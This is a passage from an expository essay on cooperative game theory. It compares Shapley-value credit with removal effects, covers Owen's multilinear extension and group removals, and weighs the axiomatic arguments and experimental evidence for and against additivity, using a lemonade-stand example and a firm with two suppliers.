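A adds 100 dollars unless A arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders, so A's share of the credit is two thirds. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) has a three-player example with the same count and share. $B_1$ adds 100 dollars only when it arrives after A and before $B_2$, which happens in one of the six orders.

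Here A and $B_1$ have a joint surplus of 100, as do A and $B_2$. All three together also earn only 100, so subtracting the two pairs' surpluses leaves a three-way joint surplus of 100 − 200 = −100. For $B_1$, the gap formula gives 100 × 1/2 − 100 × 2/3 = −16.7. This cancels its 16.7 share of the credit, so removing $B_1$ loses nothing. For A, the formula gives 50 + 50 − 66.7 = 33.3, so removing A loses 33.3 more than its share.

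The removal effects in this game add up to 100, as the shares of credit do, but no one's removal effect equals their share. Checking that the removal effects add up to the whole outcome therefore does not show that they match the shares.

If $B_1$ leaves, the total stays at 100 dollars, but the shares change. A now depends entirely on $B_2$, so the two split the total evenly. A's share falls by 16.7 dollars and $B_2$'s rises by 33.3. Casajus and Huettner's decomposition adds A's loss to $B_1$'s own share of 16.7 and subtracts $B_2$'s gain, which gives zero. A contributor can thus have credit but no removal effect, because the indirect part, the others' losses minus their gains, can be negative and cancel the contributor's own share.

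Adding suppliers widens the gap between A's credit and each supplier's. With $m$ suppliers, A adds nothing only when A arrives first, so A's credit is $100 \times m/(m+1)$ and each supplier's is $100/(m(m+1))$. With three suppliers, A gets 75 dollars and each supplier gets 8.33, the same figures as in Sempere's example of an organisation with three applicants for one post. With nine, A gets 90 dollars and the suppliers share 10. Removing A always loses 100 dollars, while removing one supplier loses nothing if there are at least two.

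### Removing several contributors at once

Removing either supplier alone costs the firm nothing, but removing both costs it 100 dollars, its whole revenue. Once $B_1$ has gone, $B_2$'s removal effect rises from zero to 100 dollars, so the firm has to recalculate removal effects after each departure.

The joint removal effect of a group $S$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) treats the joint removal effects of all groups as a game, called the dual game. It contains the same information as the original game, because subtracting each joint removal effect from $v(N)$ gives the worth of the people who remain.

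| Group removed | Summed credit | Summed removal effects | Joint removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Emma | 200 | 430 | 270 |
| You and Liam | 200 | 440 | 260 |
| Emma and Liam | 160 | 370 | 250 |
| All three friends | 280 | 620 | 280 |
| $B_1$ and $B_2$ | 33.3 | 0 | 100 |

Emma and Liam together have 160 dollars of credit. If both stay away, You earn 30 dollars alone, so the loss is 250. Their separate removal effects add up to 370 dollars, which is too much because the sum counts twice the 120 dollars that are earned only when both take part. For the suppliers, the sum is too small because the surplus counted twice is negative.

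Removing a group ends every joint surplus that involves at least one of its members. The group's credit includes only its members' part of each surplus, so the difference is the part that belongs to the people who stay:

$$\bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr] - \sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i(v) = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T)\, \frac{|T \setminus S|}{|T|}$$

If Emma and Liam are removed together, only You stays, with half of the 40 dollars, half of the 60 and a third of the 120. These shares add up to 20 + 30 + 40 = 90, which is the difference between the loss of 250 and the pair's credit of 160. Surpluses produced entirely within the removed group do not contribute to the difference. If the group is the whole of $N$, nobody stays, and the loss and the credit are both 280.

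Someone who knows everyone's Shapley values can therefore work out how much would be lost if everyone left, but usually not if only two people did. Kępczyński and Skibski designed the Union Shapley value for such cases. It scores a whole group based on the effect of removing its members together.

### Attending part of the time

People often cut back without leaving altogether. Owen, a mathematician, provided a way to model this when he introduced the multilinear extension (Owen, 1972, *Multilinear Extensions of Games*). It replaces the question of who is present with the probability $x_j$ that each contributor $j$ is present. If the contributors decide independently, the expected outcome is

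$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j) = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} \Delta(T) \prod_{j \in T} x_j$$

The first sum weights each coalition's worth by the probability that exactly its members turn up. The second sum is easier to use. A joint surplus appears only on days when everyone needed to produce it turns up, and the product is the probability that they all do.

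Suppose you and Emma always come, and Liam comes on half the days. The stand takes in 280 dollars when he is there and 90 when he isn't, so it averages 185. The expected loss is 95 dollars, which is half of his removal effect, while half of his credit is only 40 dollars. When only one person comes less often, the expected loss is always proportional to that person's removal effect, because each term of $f$ contains their probability at most once.

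| Who attends half the time | Expected takings | Expected loss | Half their credit | Half their summed removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liam | 185 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| Emma and Liam | 125 | 155 | 80 | 185 |
| All three | 70 | 210 | 140 | 310 |

When several people attend less often, neither measure gives the right answer. If all three friends independently attend half the time, then on average what they earn alone falls to a half, the surpluses of pairs fall to a quarter, and the surplus of all three falls to an eighth. The expected total is 30 + 25 + 15 = 70 dollars, which is a quarter of the full 280, whereas in an additive game it would be half.

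Removal effects estimate the loss from small cuts better than shares of credit do. If each friend independently misses one day in ten, expected takings fall by about 58 dollars. A tenth of the total credit is 28 dollars, and a tenth of the summed removal effects is 62. The second estimate is slightly too high because some absences coincide, and a surplus that depends on several absent friends is lost only once that day.

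The multilinear extension also shows where credit and loss lie on a single curve. Let everyone else attend with the same probability $t$. The expected amount that You add is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{\text{You}}}(t, t, t) = 30 + 100t + 120t^2$$

At $t = 0$ nobody else comes, and You add your solo worth of 30. At $t = 1$ everyone else comes, and You add 250, the removal effect. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of this amount over all attendance rates from 0 to 1:

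$$\varphi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

For You, the integral is 30 + 50 + 40 = 120. Credit reflects a contributor's effect on the stand at every level of attendance, including when it is nearly empty, whereas the removal effect reflects only their effect on the stand as it actually runs.

Owen's formula helps in large games, where nobody can evaluate every coalition. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on valuing datasets, describes a sampling method based on it. The method draws an attendance rate at random, includes each other contributor with that probability, and records what $i$ adds to the resulting group. The average over many draws approaches $i$'s Shapley value. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate exact Shapley values for comparison with sampled ones.

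### Half effort and half attendance

The figure of 70 dollars depends on the friends being absent independently of one another. If they all come on the same half of the days, they average 140 dollars. If You come only on the days when Emma and Liam are both away, the stand earns 30 dollars every day. Everyone attends half the time in both arrangements, so attendance rates alone do not determine the loss.

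In the multilinear extension, Liam brings all of his sugar on the days he comes and none on the others. If he instead made half the effort by coming every day with half as much sugar, customers might not notice, and the loss would be close to zero. Or the lemonade might sell no better than it does without him, and the loss would be the full 190 dollars. The loss cannot be calculated from the table of worths, because the table has no row for a stand with half of Liam's sugar.

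The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's fuzzy games include the missing figures. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) describes them as games in which players can take part at various levels, and a coalition's worth depends on those levels. To use one here, someone has to find out what the stand would earn with half the sugar, a quarter of it and so on. Anyone who just multiplies Liam's removal effect by one half is guessing that those earnings lie on a straight line.

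### When credit and loss agree

Credit and loss agree in every additive game, but they can also agree by coincidence in other games, when positive and negative surpluses cancel. Suppose three people each earn 50 dollars alone, any two of them earn 140 together, and all three earn 210. Each pair has a surplus of 40, and the three have a joint surplus of 210 − 150 − 120 = −60. The gap between a person's loss and credit is half the surplus of each pair they belong to plus two thirds of the joint surplus, which is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. Each person's credit is therefore 70 dollars, and removing any one of them reduces the total by the same amount.

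These three people interact, because each adds 50 dollars alone, 90 when joining one other person and 70 when joining two. If one person leaves, the loss is 70 dollars, which equals that person's credit. If two leave together, the loss is 160 dollars, although their combined credit is 140. A match between credit and removal effect for every single contributor therefore does not show that the game is additive or that the match will hold for groups.

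### Bounds on credit

Exact agreement is rare, but in some games one can at least say on which side of the loss the credit must lie. Game theorists call a game convex if what a contributor adds never falls when the group they join gets larger. A contributor then adds least when joining nobody and most when joining everyone else. Since the Shapley value is an average of these additions, it lies between solo worth and removal effect:

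$$v(\{i\}) \le \varphi_i(v) \le v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The lemonade stand is convex, so the bounds hold, but they are far apart. They run from 30 to 250 dollars for You, from 20 to 180 for Emma and from 10 to 190 for Liam.

The same limits apply to other divisions. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) considers the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its own worth. You could not receive more than 250 dollars in the core, because Emma and Liam would then have less than 30 between them and could earn more by running their own stand. In a convex game, the removal effect is the largest share a contributor can receive in the core, and the solo worth is the smallest.

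Where a contributor's credit falls between their solo worth and the loss from removing them depends on how many people each surplus needs. If only pairs interact, the credit is exactly halfway, because it includes half of every surplus that the contributor's removal would end. In that case, the loss is twice the credit minus the solo worth, whether the surpluses are positive or negative.

Delbianco and Tohmé show that some statistical models have this simple structure. In their game, the contributors are a model's input features, and the worth of a set of features is the variance of the predictions when only those features vary. For a linear model, the surplus of two features is $2\beta_i\beta_j\sigma_{ij}$, where the $\beta$s are their coefficients and $\sigma_{ij}$ is their covariance, and all larger groups have a surplus of zero. Take two features with coefficients and variances of 1.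 If their correlation is 0.5, together they are worth 3 and each gets 1.5 of the credit, but removing either lowers the total by 2. If the correlation is −0.5, together they are worth 1 and each gets 0.5 of the credit, but removing either leaves the total unchanged.

Delbianco and Tohmé also calculated all $2^{15}$ worths for a more flexible model, which forecasts retail orders from 15 features using gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. They found large surpluses for groups of up to five features. The core was empty, so the game was not convex, and neither the bounds nor the midpoint rule could be relied on.

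At the lemonade stand, the midpoints are 140 dollars for You and 100 each for Emma and Liam. Each is 20 dollars above the Shapley value, because a midpoint includes half of the 120-dollar surplus and the Shapley value includes a third. In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to quickly estimate the credit of a model's features. They start from the midpoints and adjust them by equal amounts until they sum to the whole outcome. Subtracting 20 dollars from each friend's midpoint gives 120, 80 and 80, which is exact here because the only surplus beyond those of pairs comes from all three friends together. With four or more contributors, the method can be wrong, although Hiraki and colleagues report close agreement with exact Shapley values on models of house prices. For 20 features, it needs 42 worths instead of more than a million.

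When what a contributor adds never rises as the group grows, the inequalities reverse. Newton's credit of one half lies between his removal effect of zero and his solo worth of 1. Many games fit neither pattern. For example, $B_1$ adds nothing alone and nothing when A and $B_2$ are both present, so its solo worth and removal effect are both zero. It still gets 16.7 dollars of credit because it adds value when it arrives after A and before $B_2$. Hiraki and colleagues' method gives zero to any contributor whose solo worth and removal effect are both zero, so it would assign all 100 dollars to A.

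## The case for additivity and the Shapley division

Every efficient rule leaves a gap between credit and loss at the lemonade stand, so the gap alone is not an objection to the Shapley value. Someone who wants to hand out exactly $280 still has to choose between the Shapley value, which gives You $120, and the nucleolus, which gives You $103.33. The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and the nucleolus satisfies all but additivity. Anyone who prefers $120 therefore needs a reason to accept additivity, or some other condition that leads to the same division.

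### Merging and splitting the accounts

Friends who run several ventures can keep an account for each one or a single account for all of them. The choice doesn't affect who did what or how much money came in, so it seems wrong for it to affect who gets the money. Under a rule that isn't additive it can, as when settling once instead of daily moved 50 dollars between A and B. A firm could draw up its accounts by day, product or customer, and if each version gives different shares, the bookkeeper can favour a colleague by merging two lines. An additive rule gives each person the same total however the accounts are arranged, provided that merging them leaves the ventures themselves unchanged, a condition critics dispute.

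Dubey (2024), in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, derives the whole division from this kind of bookkeeping. Suppose the three friends rent equipment. All three use a stall that costs 120 dollars, You and Emma share a drawing table for 40, and You and Liam share a bicycle for 60. Each also has a private expense of 30 dollars for You, 20 for Emma and 10 for Liam. The stall costs the same however many people use it, so there is no reason to charge one user more than another, and people who don't use the bicycle shouldn't pay for it. If the users of each item split its bill equally, You owe 30 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 120 dollars, and Emma and Liam owe 80 each.

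Those are the Shapley values of the cost game, in which the worth of a coalition is the total bill for everything its members use. Dubey proves that every game has a list of facilities like this one, unique apart from trivial changes such as cutting a bill in two. He also proves that splitting each bill equally produces the Shapley value. Additivity then means adding up each player's shares of the bills.

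The argument is most convincing when every facility has an ordinary cost. Representing the lemonade stand's takings this way requires imagining private benefits of 250, 180 and 190 dollars, charges of 160, 180 and 120 dollars on the three pairs, and a benefit of 120 dollars shared by all three. Splitting each item equally again gives 120, 80 and 80 dollars, but halving an imaginary charge of 160 dollars between You and Emma is much less obviously fair than halving the rent of a drawing table.

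Dubey also has to assume that the value depends only on the table of worths, not on how those worths arise. Shapley listed this premise as "Axiom I" in his 1951 memorandum, and later papers built it into the definition of a game. Anyone who thinks it matters how the money was earned can accept the division of the rent without applying it to the takings.

### Agreeing on shares before the weather is known

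The second argument concerns chance. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely tomorrow. If it is sunny, the three friends run the lemonade stand. If it rains, You and Emma can sell painted umbrellas for 120 dollars, but only if both turn up, and nobody can earn anything else. The friends could agree on a division tonight, when each coalition's worth is its average over sun and rain, or wait until the morning.

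| | You | Emma | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value if sunny | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value if rainy | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Expected Shapley value, if they wait | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Shapley value, if they agree tonight | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Expected nucleolus share, if they wait | 81.67 | 76.67 | 41.67 |
| Nucleolus share, if they agree tonight | 77.50 | 72.50 | 50 |

Under the Shapley value, it makes no difference whether Liam and the other two settle tonight or in the morning. Under the nucleolus, settling tonight is worth 8.33 dollars more to Liam, so he would press for an agreement and the other two would stall until morning. Waiting reveals nothing about anyone's contribution, so a rule that rewards waiting or hurrying looks arbitrary.

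Additivity guarantees that players receive the same total shares whether two games are divided separately or as one combined game. Hart (1990) notes in *Advances in Value Theory* that the axiom can also be stated with an average in place of a sum. If chance decides between two equally likely games, a player's value beforehand is the average of that player's values in the two games. Unlike the bookkeeping argument, this version doesn't require two ventures to run side by side without affecting each other, because only one of the games takes place.

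Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, contains a similar condition. Under its independence axiom, someone who prefers prospect A to prospect B should also prefer a gamble that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same gamble with B in place of A. C is common to both gambles, so it should not affect the choice. Together with some more technical axioms, this implies that the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Similarly, under an additive rule, Liam's prospects in the rain don't affect what he is due in the sun.

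Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, studied the Shapley value as a measure of how much a person would like to play a given position in a game. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is a measure of preference that values a gamble at the average of its possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Roth proved that the Shapley value is such a utility for a person if and only if the person is neutral to both ordinary and strategic risk. Ordinary risk comes from chance, as in a lottery or tomorrow's weather, while strategic risk comes from the other players. If three people can earn 120 dollars only by all agreeing, any of them might end up with more or less than 40 dollars. A person who is neutral to strategic risk values a place in that negotiation at exactly 40 dollars.

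A warier person might put it at 30. If they valued the rest of your position at the lemonade stand as before, the position would be worth 110 dollars, your Banzhaf index, instead of 120. Roth's theorem therefore gives the Shapley value a clear meaning, but only for people with one particular attitude to risk. *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009) points out that people who agree about every riskless prospect may still rank lotteries differently, and so have different utility functions.

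### Trading income between sun and rain

Liam could object to this argument. The Shapley value gives him 80 dollars if it is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he may reasonably prefer a guaranteed 35 dollars, even though the gamble averages 40. If the friends care about risk, they may want to move income between the sunny game and the rainy one, and then the shares they prefer for sunny weather do depend on what they would get if it rained.

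Defenders reply that the worths in a game are already in transferable utility, a unit that players can pass to one another without loss and in which they are indifferent between a gamble and its average. If Liam's first 40 dollars matter more to him than his next 40, someone has to convert the dollar figures into that unit before using them as the game's worths.

This reply is correct about the theory, but the conversion may be impossible. Risk-averse people often have no unit that is both linear for each of them and transferable between them. Game theorists then use a more general model without transferable utility, where additivity holds only in part. Under the axioms Hart reports for that model, the sum of the shares in two games has to be a solution of the combined game only when that sum is efficient in the combined game.

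Insurance provides another answer, and it works in dollars. You and Emma could give Liam a total of 40 dollars whenever it rains, and he could give the two of you a total of 40 whenever it is sunny. He would then have 40 dollars in any weather, and the expected shares would still be 90, 70 and 40. Additivity fixes the average amounts, but the friends can still rearrange when each of them gets paid. The averages change only if Liam pays extra for the safety, and that payment can count as the price of insurance rather than a change in his credit.

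The argument from chance applies most directly to prospects, which Shapley set out to value. When people divide the credit for something that has already happened, the outcome is settled, so the argument also has to assume that a fair division is the one they would have agreed to beforehand. A critic of additivity need not accept that assumption.

### Young's theorem

Defenders can also justify the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Young (1982) proved in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* that it is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a person's share depends only on that person's own marginal contributions, a property later authors call marginality. Additivity then follows from these three axioms. Casajus's short proof showed that additivity and the null player axiom together imply marginality.

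To see how the proof works, we can calculate Emma's share without adding two divisions together. We start with a game whose only income is the 120 dollars that it takes all three friends to earn, then put back the other surpluses that involve Emma, one at a time.

| Surpluses in the game | Total | You | Emma | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (120) | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The same, plus You and Emma (40) | 160 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
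| The same, plus Emma alone (20) | 180 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

In the first game, the three of you are symmetric, so efficiency gives each of you 40. The 40 dollars that you and Emma make together don't change what Liam adds to any coalition, so by marginality he still gets 40 in the second game. You and Emma are symmetric and split the remaining 120. In the third game, neither your contributions nor Liam's have changed, so your shares stay at 60 and 40, and efficiency leaves 80 for Emma. The real stand differs from the third game only by surpluses that don't involve Emma, so her contributions are the same in both and she gets 80 there too.

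Young's full proof extends this reasoning to any number of players by induction on the number of such parts. It also needs symmetry at each stage. Hart mentions weighted versions of the Shapley value that satisfy marginality but treat symmetric players differently.

Young considered marginality only slightly stronger than the null player axiom. The nucleolus violates marginality, and an example helps show the axiom's appeal. Suppose you and Liam fall out, and the 60 dollars that the two of you used to make together disappear, so the stand's takings drop to 220. Emma adds the same amount as before to every coalition, but the nucleolus cuts her share from 93.33 to 73.33, so she bears a third of the loss even though the quarrel didn't involve her. The Shapley value leaves her share at 80 and takes 30 dollars each from you and Liam.

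Young's main theorem uses the stronger condition that a person's share must not fall if what they add to each coalition rises or stays the same. A rule that meets this condition never rewards anyone for working below their ability. The nucleolus violates even a much weaker version. Young cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which only the full group's worth rises, yet the nucleolus gives one player less.

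Marginality also has a less attractive consequence. If You and Liam found a way to make an extra 10,000 dollars together, Emma's share would stay at 80, because she adds no more than before. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, defend the Shapley division but think it may be counterintuitive for a person's share to be unaffected by everyone else's success, especially when the total changes dramatically.

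### Balanced contributions

Additivity can also be replaced by a condition that game theorists call balanced contributions. Under this condition, if either of two people leaves, the other's credit changes by the same amount. For example, the Shapley value has you and Emma each lose 60 dollars of credit if the other leaves. Myerson's 1980 theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that meets this condition for every pair.

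The condition determines the shares step by step, starting from the smallest groups. Alone, you get 30 dollars and Emma gets 20. Without Liam, you and Emma share 90 dollars and must each gain the same amount from the other's presence, so you get 50 and she gets 40. In the same way, you get 60 and Liam gets 40 of the 100 dollars you share without Emma, while Emma and Liam without you keep the 20 and 10 they get alone.

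Let $x$ be your share when all three are present. If Emma left, you would have 60, so you would lose $x - 60$. Emma must lose the same amount if you left. She would then have 20, so her share with all three present is $20 + (x - 60) = x - 40$. The same comparison with Liam gives him $10 + (x - 50)$, which is also $x - 40$. The three shares sum to 280, so $3x - 80 = 280$ and $x = 120$.

One can think of the condition as a balance of threats. Under the nucleolus, You would lose 43.33 dollars if Emma left, but she would lose 73.33 dollars if You left, so You could argue for a larger share. Under the Shapley value, no player has such an advantage over another.

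### The potential

Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell found an even more economical route. They assign a single number to each game, called its potential, and define each person's share as the amount by which the potential falls when that person leaves. Then they impose one requirement, that these falls add up to the worth of the whole group:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \left[ P(N, v) - P(N \setminus \{i\}, v) \right] = v(N)$$

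With $P$ set to zero for the empty group, the equation determines all the other potentials. For example, you and Emma have individual potentials of 30 and 20, so the pair's potential must be (90 + 30 + 20)/2 = 70.

| Who is there | Takings | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| You | 30 | 30 |
| Emma | 20 | 20 |
| Liam | 10 | 10 |
| You and Emma | 90 | 70 |
| You and Liam | 100 | 70 |
| Emma and Liam | 30 | 30 |
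| All three | 280 | 150 |

The potential is 150 with You and 30 without, a difference of 120. If either Emma or Liam leaves, it falls to 70, a difference of 80. Kępczyński and Skibski give the general formula for the potential, which divides each joint surplus by the number of people who produce it and adds up the results.

In this sense, the Shapley value is a removal effect, but on the potential rather than the takings. The potential isn't actual money, so this doesn't help someone who wants to know how much the takings would fall if you left. It does give defenders a reason to regard the Shapley value as a correction of removal effects, because the potential is the only measure for which the drops from removing each member separately always add up to what the group produced.

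Both this approach and balanced contributions avoid the unplayable games that even Neyman's version of the uniqueness proof requires. Hart stresses that the potential of a game depends only on that game and its subgames, the games that remain when some players are absent. At the lemonade stand, these are days when someone stays at home. A critic who objects to applying axioms to fictitious stands therefore can't raise that objection here, although both derivations do assume that the friends would use the same rule on days when one of them is missing.

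### Shifting income on paper

Basteck and Huettner approach the question by considering people who try to cheat. The contributors themselves often supply the worths in the table. Suppose You and Emma report that the 40 dollars you produce together are due to your posters alone. The two of you could enter this consistently, so that You earn 70 alone and 140 with Liam, or you could change only the figure for You alone.

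| Reported figures | You | Emma | Liam | You and Emma together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 120 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| You alone 70, You and Liam 140 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| You alone 70, You and Liam 100 | 133.33 | 73.33 | 73.33 | 206.67 |

The consistent version moves 20 dollars from Emma to You but leaves the pair's joint share and Liam's share unchanged. Basteck and Huettner call this property reallocation-proofness. It applies when a group shifts worth among its own members without changing its total or what outsiders add to any coalition. The nucleolus lacks this property. On the same false figures, it would raise the pair's joint share from 196.67 to 210 dollars at Liam's expense.

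A second condition, weak coalitional monotonicity, prevents groups from profiting when only their own worth falls, for instance because they hide part of what they can do. Nearly every rule in the literature satisfies it, including the nucleolus. Basteck and Huettner prove that these two conditions can replace additivity in Shapley's theorem unless there are exactly two contributors. With two, efficiency already implies reallocation-proofness, and rules other than the Shapley value also meet the conditions.

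The protection is incomplete. In the last row of the table, the false report also lowers what Liam seems to add when he joins You, from 70 dollars to 30, and the pair gains 6.67 dollars. Basteck and Huettner give a similar case from advertising, where the managers of search and email ads gain 2 points of credit by attributing 12 customers to email in a way that distorts the contribution of display ads. An equal split is the only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents this kind of manipulation, but it ignores the disputed figures and pays people who contribute nothing.

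Basteck and Huettner concede that additivity has less moral appeal than the other three axioms, which require a rule to be efficient, treat players symmetrically and give nothing to null players. But a critic who replaces the Shapley value with another rule that satisfies those three gives up more than additivity. In some games, the new rule changes a person's share although that person's contributions stay the same. It also makes some pair of people depend on each other unequally. With three or more contributors, it lets some group gain by shifting or hiding its worth.

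These theorems cannot prove that the Shapley division is fair. Given the other axioms, each replacement for additivity leads to the same rule, so someone who is certain that the rule is wrong in a particular case can conclude that all the replacements are wrong too. But the theorems make that rejection harder to defend, because the critic has to explain what is wrong with several conditions that seem reasonable for different reasons.

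### How people divide money in experiments

Two teams have tested whether people actually divide money this way. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people, most of them students, to divide money among three others in seven games. Their own payment was the same whatever they chose. In one version, the three recipients had won the components of their joint earnings in a trivia quiz, and in another, a computer had assigned the components at random. In the third, the recipients were fictional musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. No recipient could earn anything alone in any game. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 people who had divided the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were symmetric.

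On average, people's choices respected symmetry and came very close to additivity. In one game, the first recipient could earn 40 dollars with either of the others, and all three together could also earn 40. A second game was the same except that all three together earned 70. Subtracting the first game from the second leaves a game in which only the full group earns anything, 30 dollars, which people would presumably split equally. If so, additivity requires each recipient to get 10 dollars more in the second game than in the first.

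| Average share in the quiz version | Total of 40 | Total of 70 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 17.70 | 27.71 | 10.01 |
| Second recipient | 11.42 | 21.57 | 10.15 |
| Third recipient | 10.88 | 20.72 | 9.84 |

Most of the other comparisons gave similar results, but in a second test of additivity, two of the three musicians received amounts that differed significantly from the prediction.

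Most people violated the null player axiom, which gives nothing to a recipient who adds nothing to any coalition. Of the 60 dollars available, such a recipient still got an average of 11.34 dollars in the quiz version and 13 dollars in the random version. Between 27% and 35% of people, depending on the version, gave the null player nothing.

De Clippel and Rozen show that in three-person games where nobody earns anything alone, every rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity is a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split. The average choices in their experiment fitted such a mixture closely. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 both when recipients earned their positions through a quiz and when they received them at random, so earning a position apparently made no difference. People leaned towards an equal split in those two versions, but towards the Shapley value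 in the version with musicians, where its weight was 0.61.

Equal splits weaken this support for the Shapley division. An equal split is itself additive, so anyone who always divides equally satisfies additivity without looking at the coalitions. Among people who departed from an equal split in at least one of the two games in the table, only 17 in the quiz version, 14 in the random version and 24 in the musicians' version satisfied additivity exactly. De Clippel and Rozen reasonably point out that small errors can break an exact equality, and they found that the distributions of choices agreed with additivity even without the equal splitters.

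The result also depends on the kind of game. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) ran two online experiments with 75 and 74 paid workers, who divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game. In these games, the characters could also earn gold alone. Symmetry still held in 87% of the relevant divisions, but only 11% of divisions gave a null player nothing, and the divisions also violated additivity.

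To test additivity, d'Eon and Larson compared games that were identical except that every character's solo worth was 5 pieces higher in one than in the other. The total stayed at 60, so under additivity and symmetry the shares should not have changed. They stayed the same in 58% of comparisons, and d'Eon and Larson attribute most of these to people who always divided equally. The others paid great attention to solo worths. In one game, the first character could earn 10 pieces alone and the other two nothing, but the second could earn more with the third than the first could. This made up for the difference in solo worth, so the Shapley values were 25, 25 and 10. Most people chose a division between an equal split and giving everything to the first character.

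People in both experiments saw tables of worths rather than joint surpluses, and solo worths are the easiest figures in such a table to base a claim on. De Clippel and Rozen had set solo worths to zero, which may be why the divisions in their data fit additivity so much better. The experiments also count against marginality, Young's replacement for additivity. An efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies marginality must give null players nothing, so people who gave money to a character who added nothing were rejecting marginality as well as the null player axiom. Divisions fit weaker conditions better. In d'Eon and Larson's two experiments, 89% and 96% of divisions never gave one character less than another when the first added at least as much to every coalition.

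Dubey reports a very different reaction when he put the problem of shared facilities to high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians. He says they all found it evident that users should split the cost of each facility equally, which yields the Shapley value. His report is an anecdote in a footnote, without numbers or a procedure. But it is compatible with the experiments, because Dubey's listeners heard the problem already divided into separate bills, while the laboratory participants would have had to work out the parts themselves.

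## The case against additivity, and divisions that do without it

The best-known objection to additivity came soon after the axiom itself, in the 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued that a game made by adding two others has its own structure, so people need not play it as if the two were still separate. If they bargain differently in the combined game, there seems to be little reason for each person's share to equal the sum of their shares in the separate games.

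The firm with two suppliers illustrates the objection. A makes a product that sells for 100 dollars and needs a part from either $B_1$ or $B_2$. Suppose A also gets a special order that pays 100 dollars but needs both suppliers. If the three negotiate the two contracts separately, A can play the suppliers off against each other over the regular product and keep almost all the money. Nobody is replaceable on the special order, so they might split it equally. A would then end up with about 133 dollars and each supplier with about 33.

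If a single meeting covers both contracts, a supplier can refuse the special order unless A also pays well for the regular part. A and one supplier can earn only 100 dollars without the other supplier, while all three together can earn 200. Each supplier can now hold out for far more than 33 dollars, although the contracts and the money are the same as before.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, define a solution as a systematic description of the outcomes that may emerge in a family of games. On that definition, additivity is a prediction about how people bargain, and the two meetings show how that prediction could fail. They call the axiom "mathematically convenient". Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) quote that phrase in their case against the Shapley value, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

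Defenders have several replies. Moretti and Patrone (2008), in *Transversality of the Shapley value*, agree that additivity is the most debatable of Shapley's conditions, but they point out that Luce and Raiffa were criticising the value as an arbitration scheme, a rule for settling disputes, whereas Shapley had proposed it as a measure of what a position in a game is worth. This reply is weaker than it seems, because anyone who wants to know what A's position is worth still needs to know whether there will be one meeting or two. Their stronger point is that additivity is often a natural condition when people divide costs, since how they split the rent need not affect how they split the electricity bill.

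A second reply is to require additivity only for unrelated games, as *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) does when it extends the Shapley axioms to games described by the players' strategies. A defender could say that A's two contracts are related once a supplier can use one as leverage in the other. But a table of worths doesn't record whether the contracts are discussed at the same meeting, so a rule that depends only on the table can't distinguish related contracts from unrelated ones. The argument from chance avoids this problem more cleanly, because only one of its two games takes place.

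### Voting rules have no sum

In some applications, such as voting, the sum of two games isn't a valid game. Every group of voters in a voting game has a worth of 1 or 0, but adding two such games gives the group of all voters a worth of 2. Additivity therefore doesn't restrict a rule that applies only to voting games. Dubey proved in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* that Shapley's axioms don't single out one rule for the usual kinds of voting game, and that a variant of one axiom restores uniqueness.

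The replacement, which Moretti and Patrone call the transfer axiom, combines voting rules without adding them. Suppose the three friends vote on the lemonade recipe. Under one rule, a proposal passes if You and Emma both approve, and under another, it passes if You and Liam both approve. Combining these gives a lenient rule, under which a proposal must meet at least one of the two conditions, and a strict rule, under which it must meet both. The transfer axiom requires each person's shares under the lenient and strict rules to add up to the same total as their shares under the two original rules.

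| A proposal passes if the supporters include | You | Emma | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and Emma | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| You and Liam | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| You and at least one of the others (lenient) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| All three (strict) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

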